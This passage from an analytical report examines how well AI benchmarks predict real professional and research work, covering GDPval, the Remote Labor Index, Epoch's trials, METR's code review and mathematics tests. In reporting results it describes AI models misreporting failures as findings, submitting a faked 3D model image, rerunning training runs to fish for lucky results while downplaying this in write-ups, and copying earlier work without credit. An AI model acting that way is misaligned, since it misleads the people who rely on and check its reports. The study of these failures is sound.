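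Hardt argues that model rankings hold up much better than scores when the test data changes. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* recounts that when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for it in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models was almost unchanged. In a second experiment, researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* concludes that rankings, rather than accuracy figures, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

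The results for language models partly support this. Correcting HLE's answer key raised the scores but left the ranking almost unchanged. However, ImageNot compared designs that had all learned from the same data. Frontier models learn from different and mostly secret data, and a developer can prepare a model for one benchmark more than another, so their ranking is less likely to carry over between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ranked first on GPQA Diamond but last of four on HLE, which one would not expect from the ImageNet results. Saturation makes rankings less reliable still, because once scores are within sampling error of each other, their order is partly due to chance.

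A ranking can help a laboratory that has already decided to use AI choose which model to try first, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to let a model analyse data without supervision. For that, the laboratory needs to know how often the model makes serious mistakes in that kind of analysis, because even the highest-ranked model may make too many.

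## Expert-graded trials on professional work

Testers can measure how often a model makes serious mistakes in a job by giving it tasks that professionals have done, along with the files, instructions and accounts a worker would have. Experts in the field then judge the result, which might be a spreadsheet, a report or a working web page. Good results can differ a great deal, so an answer key can't cover them all.

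Graders may score work against a rubric, compare it blind with human work, or ask whether a client would accept it, and the same file can do well by one method and fail by another. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes an example from GDPval, a set of work tasks from OpenAI. The model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare an Excel quote for a prospective client, using a price list it is given and World Health Organization standards it has to look up online. A quote that is neat and correct, except that one product doesn't meet those standards, could get such mixed results.

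Suppose an AI-written quote meets nine of the ten requirements in a rubric but lists equipment that isn't compliant. A grader using the rubric might give it 90%. A client who needs compliant equipment would reject it, so it would score zero on a test of acceptance. In a blind comparison, the grader sees the AI's quote beside a professional's without knowing which is which, so the result depends partly on the professional's work. If the professional's quote contains an arithmetic error, the flawed AI quote may win.

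Blind comparisons also need a rule for ties. If graders prefer the model in 35% of cases, prefer the professional in 35%, and call 30% ties, the two are equally good. The model scores 65% if ties are added to its wins, but 50% if each tie counts as half a win. Neither score measures how often a client could use the model's work, because both pieces of work in a comparison could be poor.

### Epoch's trials on its own work

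Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a first trial in February. The researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from work at Epoch that ought to be hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it, and judged whether the output was good enough to use.

None of the three attempts succeeded. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The page ran, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article from survey data, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of an article onto a newsletter site but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026.

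Epoch followed this in October with a larger trial, the Epoch Automation Reports, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help. Epoch's rubric listed what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

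In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. The best models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. For the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even on the clearly defined tasks.

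Hong's November report covers six more models, again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Anthropic's model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's scored the same as its own. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, so the verdict depends partly on whether Epoch would otherwise use an employee or a contractor.

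### Failures on the research tasks

One October task was a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget (the limit on how much text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A careful researcher would probably have opened a few of the empty replies, noticed that they had hit the limit, raised it and rerun the experiment. Finding such problems is one of the main reasons for doing a pilot. The mistake is also hard for others to catch, because someone reading only the write-up would see a clear result with a percentage. The researcher in Owen's interviews described the same difficulty in telling a bad method from an agent's error.

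GPT-6 Astra might well have identified the cause if an exam question had described the empty runs and given the token limit. In the pilot, it had to detect the problem unprompted, in an experiment it had designed, when it already had an apparent finding.

Models could also suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Hong reports that in November they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These weaknesses are in deciding, designing and analysing, and the exams hardly test the first two. Results from a separate test, InnovationEval, are consistent with this. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that models' best efforts on it reached 15% of the gains from a human-designed training method.

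### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Models with the same average score can differ in how many tasks they finish. A model that scores 65% on every task finishes none of them, while one that scores 100% on half the tasks and 30% on the rest has the same average but could take over half the work. The leading models in Epoch's trial were like the first, since Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had handed it in.

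Rubric items also differ in difficulty, and a model tends to satisfy the easier ones. Proposing a research question and designing a workable experiment might each earn one mark, though the second takes far more time and skill. The remaining 35% could contain most of the hard work. Items also depend on one another. Correcting the token budget means changing one number, but someone then has to rerun the experiment and rewrite the analysis and conclusions.

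A rubric score can be much higher than the chance of completing the task. If a task has 20 essential requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.65²⁰, or about 0.02%. That chance rises to about 2% at 82% per requirement, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Real errors cluster, because a model that misunderstands the assignment will fail several requirements at once, so these figures understate the chance of complete success. The shape of the curve is still a reason to expect a period of rising rubric scores with little automation, followed by rapid automation.

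Unfinished work can save time if it is quick to repair. If a report takes a person ten hours, and checking the AI draft takes two hours and fixing it takes three, the person saves five. If the errors are scattered and the checker has to redo the analysis to find them, the draft may save no time, which was Ho's experience with the article. A rubric score doesn't distinguish these cases because it records the number of faults, not the time needed to find and repair them.

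Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore partly depends on which tasks Epoch kept. If the October set had kept a twelfth task with a score near 100%, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

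### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam and GDPx

Epoch's trial covers one small employer. Other groups have tried to cover much more of the economy, and their results range from near failure to parity with professionals.

| Test | Tasks | Standard | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors | Blind comparison with a professional's work | GPT-5.2 at parity with experts |
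| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | Would a client accept it? | Best agent 2.5% in the first results |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 technical and professional fields | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit available | GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks in five areas (October) | Rubric for an employee's work | Claude Fable 5.2 82% (November) |

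*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) covers occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the models' files with those made by professionals. The occupations are mostly outside science, so GDPval measures office and professional work more than research. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025, graders preferred the best model's work or called it a tie in just under half of the comparisons. A few months later, GPT-5.2 won or tied in more than half.

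Epoch AI considers it significant that the wider economy showed little sign of this parity, and attributes this to the kind of task that benchmarks need. A GDPval task is self-contained because someone has already decided what the client wants, collected the files and written the instructions. In an office, employees often do this preparation themselves, ask colleagues for missing information, and learn from the reaction to a first draft. But companies also adopt new tools slowly for reasons unrelated to quality, so the weak economic effect can't by itself show that GDPval is invalid.

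The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisers of HLE. It uses whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%) and GPT-5 passed on four. Graders found 45.6% of the failures below professional quality and 35.7% incomplete or malformed.

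GPT-5 won or tied about 40% of its comparisons in GDPval but passed fewer than 2% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests how much a score depends on the choice of task and standard. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, and many required specialised software for design, video or 3D models. GDPval also gives credit for matching or beating a professional's file, even if that file is mediocre.

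The 2.5% figure is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a large rise with newer models. The testers now run each model in the strongest commercially used harness for its family, so some of the rise may come from better software around the models. The change makes sense if the aim is to learn what a customer could get done today, but it makes old and new scores harder to compare.

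Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject the approach of GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which sample the economy by selecting fields according to their share of economic output or from the O\*NET list of occupations. Their GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November, covers fields in which they expect the best models to have the greatest effect, including chip design, biology, materials science, software engineering and AI research. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is more relevant to a question about research, though it would be a poor basis for forecasting employment.

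The tasks in GDPx, written by 14 specialist partners, are hard. The leading model on release day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%. Scores are low partly because the law and finance tasks are pass or fail by default, so a contract with one bad clause gets the same mark as a blank page. Safety filters also stop several models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit. They think either ranking could be called correct, which is reasonable because a biologist whose request the model refuses gets no help, even if the model could have done the work.

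### When passing the tests is not enough

Automatic marking works best in software, where it can be compared directly with expert judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made that comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified.

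The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Code can pass a test and still break something else, ignore the project's conventions or be hard for other programmers to understand. The maintainers were also inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR used 68% as the standard for acceptable work. If maintainers accepted 34% of a set of AI changes, the set would count as half as acceptable as the human-written ones.

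OpenAI's audits found coding benchmark tests that rejected good code, while METR's reviewers rejected code that had passed the tests. A score can therefore understate how often a model solves the stated problem and overstate how often it produces usable software.

METR's result does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because the AI agents had no chance to revise in response to a maintainer's comments, as human contributors usually do. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also published by METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The proportion of one half may no longer hold, but a new study would be needed to establish the current one, because a higher test score cannot show what it is.

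### How far to trust the graders

Expert grading removes the answer key and puts people in its place, and people disagree. In GDPval, two experts looking at the same pair of files agreed about 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, suppose that one file is really better and that each grader independently spots it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

and setting this to 0.71 gives q = 0.82. If w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is really better, the expected share of wins is

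wq + (1 − w)(1 − q).

Noisy grading pulls scores towards 50%, so weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. A model that is better on 30% of tasks would appear to win 37%, and one that is never better would still appear to win 18%. Using more graders per task would reduce this distortion but take more of the experts' time.

High agreement between graders can also arise by chance when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the useful check is whether they accept the same few projects.

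Knowing who made the work can also sway a grader. Ho knew in February that every output came from AI. Epoch's employees were also setting the standard AI would have to meet to replace them, which gives them a motive to be strict, although an organisation that studies AI progress also has reasons to be fair. GDPval hides the source from graders, but an expert who has seen a lot of AI writing may recognise its typical layout and phrasing.

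AI graders are far cheaper, but they have a worse bias. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety gives a different reason for avoiding them on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a three-dimensional model, which a grader could detect only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the design software would miss it. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI says the grader can't fully replace experts.

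The problem may get worse as models learn what such graders reward. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but it is consistent with the gap between the model's benchmark results and its marks from Epoch's human graders.

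Commercial interests are harder to quantify. OpenAI owns GDPval, sells models that compete on it, and advertises GPT-6.2 on the page *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as "a new standard for professional work". In its favour, GDPval's first results ranked a Claude model above OpenAI's own. But a company can also choose when to report results, and an October article in EconoTimes (2026) on GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores notes that OpenAI gave none for GDPval. SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers and gains attention from a very hard benchmark. Companies that write tasks for a test may also sell training data to developers, which would create another route to contamination.

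Having only 11 tasks is probably the most serious weakness in Epoch's case. The uncertainty in a 17-point gap depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. If the standard deviation across tasks is 20 points, the 95% interval extends about 13 points either way and excludes zero. If it is 30 points, the interval extends about 20 points either way and includes zero. Several tasks also come from the same area, so they provide less independent evidence than 11 unrelated tasks would. GDPx has 206 tasks but a smaller gap. If we treat those tasks as a random sample with equal weights, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 2.9 points is less than one standard error of the difference.

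### A tie on exams and a gap at work

Epoch has both benchmark scores and marks for real work for the same models, which allows a small check of criterion validity, or how well the scores predict the quality of the work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a record at the time according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same. On the real work, Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, a difference that their index scores don't predict.

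The result was similar but weaker for the October pair. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the index (169 to 166 by Mantell and Stewart's figures), but the two were level on the professional tasks. In both months, the Claude model did better on Epoch's tasks than its exam results would suggest. One plausible reason is that those tasks involve a good deal of programming, at which Claude models have usually done better than their general index scores would predict.

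This is evidence against using the index to choose between two leading models for this kind of work, but much weaker evidence against using it as a general guide. In a hypothetical example, each extra index point goes with two more rubric points on average, and individual models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 10 rubric points. Across a wide range of models whose index scores have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between index and rubric scores would be 0.89. But two models with the same index score would still differ by 17 or more rubric points in nearly a quarter of cases. Among leading models, whose index scores might have a standard deviation of only 3, the correlation would fall to 0.51.

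Two models are too few to distinguish this situation from one in which exams are useless, because a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1, or undefined if the scores tie. Six models, the number in each of Epoch's trials, are also too few. If six models gave a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.96, which includes both no relationship and an almost perfect one. Raising the lower end to 0.4 would require about 23 models, and they would have to be more independent than successive versions from the same two companies.

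The criterion is also uncertain. GDPx ranks GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2, the reverse of Epoch's order. The difference on GDPx is small and could be due to chance, but it could also reflect the kind of work tested, since a model that is good at chip design and finance may not be good at research reports and graphics. An exam might therefore predict performance on one kind of work but not another. A laboratory that wants to use exam scores to choose models would do better to collect a few dozen tasks from its own projects, grade the models' answers blind, and add new models as developers release them.

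## Tests on whole research projects and unsolved problems

Some testers give models unsolved problems or ask them to discover something through their own experiments. Mathematics suits such tests well because a model needs no laboratory to find a proof, and a computer can check it.

By the summer of 2026, AI had settled some famous open problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, discovered with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Epoch AI calls autonomous results like OpenAI's an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but such results don't measure how often a model will succeed.

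*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski (Epoch AI) and Bloom, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao described four weaknesses of such evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. It is unclear how much help the model got from mathematicians. And much of a solution may already have been in the literature. The paper adds that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

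### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős was built to avoid these weaknesses. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 were still open. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it.

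One of them, number 126 on the website, concerns the sums of pairs taken from n different whole numbers, and how many primes divide at least one of those sums. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. The conjecture is that the smallest possible number of primes grows faster than the logarithm of n.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the original statement without adding assumptions. There is no answer key that could contain errors, although a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean would have a similar effect. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

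Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models at the launch on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. It proved conjecture number 126 in 16 hours for $247 and disproved another in 15 hours for $218. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0%. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the same run, but Epoch didn't count it because the attempt cost $405, which was over the limit. This happened because Astra's prices were not yet public and Epoch had used those of a cheaper model.

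The scores alone barely separate Astra from the other four models. Two successes in 68 give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%, and a model with a true success rate of 4% would have about a 6% chance of solving nothing. Repeated attempts give stronger evidence, because Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, never spending more than $271, while each of the other models failed on both. Luck is unlikely to explain this, so Astra had some ability on these two problems that the others lacked.

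Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Astra completed two to five attempts on 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, so another attempt of the same kind would probably not solve most of them.

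The Lean requirement makes the scores lower than they would be for mathematics alone. A model could find a correct argument for an Erdős problem but run out of money while formalising it. The written disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone and by any method. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

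### Proofs read by referees

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors have solved these problems but not published the solutions, so the organisers know that a reasonably short proof exists for each. OpenAI and Anthropic donate to the project, but the organisers run the tests themselves and hide the systems' names from the referees.

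*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round held that spring, in which each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. They then ran four systems for up to 24 hours with no human help. Two or three specialists reviewed each of the 39 resulting proofs as they would for a journal, and a proof passed if it needed no more than minor revisions.

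Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ProofCouncil, a harness in which several companies' models consult each other, got six or seven right, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone got four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs were close to the line between needing minor and major revisions.

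The referees found faults that could not be found with an answer key. The systems tended to work out routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof from the contributor's earlier work. Several of the solutions submitted for that problem copied the earlier paper's terms and labels without citing it, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would have counted as plagiarism if a human had done it. But on a problem about random processes, one system found a correct proof by a new route that impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

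The third round, in October, allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a system could score lower for a wrong proof than for submitting nothing. A proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The base models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

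| System | Main models used | Correct proofs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege submitted only five proofs, and three were correct. That record is better than it looks if a wrong proof would waste a mathematician's time. The harness, meaning the software built around the model, mattered a great deal. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra did alone, but cost $1,888 for the whole set against Astra's $36. MerLean also used Astra and solved three fewer, so adding more software to a strong model doesn't always help.

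ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round. The increase could reflect better models, easier problems or luck. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems, seven correct proofs give a 95% interval of about 40% to 89% for the success rate.

Checking the proofs was a large job, and each round needed about thirty specialists. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A mathematician who uses a model for research has to do the same checking, usually without two or three colleagues to help. Citations also remained a weakness. In the third round, reviewers judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

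### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. It had attempted about 4,000 problems in total, so it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%.

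Even at that rate, the release was a major research achievement. One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, and mathematicians had ruled them out only in a region along its edge that gets thinner higher up the strip. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. This means the usual estimate of how many primes there are below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8).

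Mathematicians who read the papers also recognised familiar ideas applied to new problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had drawn on that technique, and on papers that used it, in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Reusing old methods makes the model's originality hard to measure, but it is no reason to discount the results, since human mathematicians also make discoveries this way.

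OpenAI partly answered Tao's criticisms by disclosing how many problems the model had attempted, which allows outsiders to calculate a success rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average covers only the results, so how much computing the failures used is still unknown. OpenAI also says the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, which makes it hard to judge how much people guided the rest. The release also included no comparison with other models on the same 4,000 problems.

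By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. They also note that OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%, five times the rate in October. Differences in the problems could produce this gap even if the model had not changed.

### What near-perfect Tier 4 scores predicted

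Results depend heavily on which problems are chosen. For example, in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and drew 200 at random, each from a different paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them first, a stronger version of it tried the ones it did not solve, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained.

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the conjectures in the sample. An AI reviewer accepted 84% of these, or about 52% of the sample. The median cost of a first attempt was about $1, and the medians for all three passes add up to about $3.

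Many of these solutions would have contributed little. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were standard examples that a specialist would try early. One was a graph with a single point, which refuted the conjecture as written but probably not as intended. A researcher would welcome the correction but wouldn't consider the underlying question settled.

These results let us compare GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 with results on problems closer to research.

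| Test | Who attempted it | Result | Spending per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third round | GPT-6 Astra | 70% correct | $3.60 |
| 200 random conjectures | Three GPT models in turn | 52% accepted by an AI reviewer | About $1 to $3 |
| OpenAI's list of about 4,000 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | 9% with solutions or progress | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for each result |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 3% solved | Up to $300 |

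Tier 4 scores ranked the models reasonably well but predicted their success rate on the Erdős problems very poorly. Four of the five models tested on those problems have a Tier 4 score in OpenAI's table, and of those four, only Astra, which had the highest score, solved any. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because the only model to solve any would have the highest score one time in four by chance. If Astra had done as well on the Erdős problems as on Tier 4, it would have solved about 66 instead of two. Claude Fable 5 solved none despite scoring 87.8% on Tier 4.

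Astra did much worse on the Erdős problems than in First Proof, even though its budget for each Erdős problem was about 80 times larger. Difficulty probably explains most of the gap. For each First Proof problem, one group of mathematicians had already found a proof of at most 12 pages, whereas most of the Erdős problems had remained unsolved for decades despite a great deal of attention. The conditions also differed, since Astra could search the web in First Proof and write its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Tier 4 requires even less than First Proof, because a correct final answer is enough without a proof.

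Comparing results on the same 68 Erdős problems keeps difficulty constant. Epoch's attempts with Astra had solved five by the launch. Eight weeks later, the total from all sources was 17. A stronger model is a likely reason for much of this increase, since many of the solutions came at once in OpenAI's release. But OpenAI wasn't working under Epoch's $300 limit or in Epoch's harness, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone.

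Selection can change a success rate without any change in the model. Suppose that a model solves 60% of routine conjectures and 3% of famous ones. On a list that is one tenth routine, its success rate is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 3% = 8.7%.

If half the list is routine, the rate is 31.5%. A company could honestly report either figure, but a reader who doesn't know how the company chose the problems could mistake the difference for progress.

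A model with a low success rate on hard problems can still contribute to an important discovery if people try enough problems or guide it well. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the Erdős problems, yet Alpöge had already used it to find the Jacobian counterexample. The success rate on similar problems is more useful to a mathematician with one particular problem to solve, but a few major successes among thousands of failures may matter more to someone asking whether AI will change mathematics.

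High Tier 4 scores were thus a sign that models were getting close to solving important open problems, as became clear by October. The scores gave little idea of which problems models would solve, or how many.

All of these tests also give the model the question, so a model could solve all 68 Erdős problems without showing that it could have posed one. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

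### Discovering a training method

Machine learning research usually has no equivalent of a proof. A researcher proposes a method, trains models with it and tries to tell a real improvement from random variation. InnovationEval tests whether AI can carry out that whole process. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a method that beats a strong existing one for the later stages of training a language model. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

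The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Measured generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, and counting only the part of the method that fell within the task, it achieved the 15% mentioned earlier. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

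Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts indicate that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

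The write-ups also described the methods at length but barely acknowledged earlier work or how little the methods contributed. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which reduces the time such a model can save. An exam with an answer key would not reveal this tendency to exaggerate, because the examinee has no experimental results to report.

By the time Epoch finished the write-up, newer models had come out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Astra could probably have answered an exam question about how SDPO works, but it could not reproduce the method's results.

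InnovationEval has only one target, SDPO, which is a serious limitation because another method might have been much easier or harder for a model to match. SDPO is also an idea that worked, while many ideas that researchers try never lead to a useful method. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, then count how many matched SDPO. Two leading models still failed at a task that people had accomplished, but the result doesn't establish how far their ability was from an ordinary researcher's. Each new round also needs a new target, because a published method soon enters the training data.

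Other tests are broader. MLS-Bench asks models to propose better methods for 140 machine learning research tasks in 12 fields. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes the results as not very optimistic in *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026). FrontierML gives agents 12 hours and powerful GPUs for each of 25 research challenges, and all five models tested fell below its target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. These results make it less likely that InnovationEval's single target was unusually hard for models, though the tasks and standards differ.

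Cost limits the scale of such tests. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that AI research at a realistic scale takes a lot of computing power, and that the most important work happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it. A test that an independent group can afford may therefore leave out the decisions that matter most at a large laboratory, such as whether a promising small experiment justifies a very expensive training run.

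Success with Lean proofs or GPU experiments is weak evidence that a model can run a laboratory research project, even if the same model does well on written biology questions. A biology experiment can take weeks, and a negative result may mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that a sample was spoiled. A model can't find out which by rerunning a program, and someone has to handle the samples.

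## Studies of people using AI in research and technical work

In most laboratories, people handle the samples and use AI models as one of their tools, so some studies measure what people achieve with a model instead of what the model can do alone. A model that can give the right answer may not help if the user asks the wrong question, distrusts the reply or can't carry out the instructions. A weaker model may still help a good deal if its mistakes are easy to spot. Users also need time to check the output, and saving time at a desk may not speed up the research if they then have to wait for an instrument.

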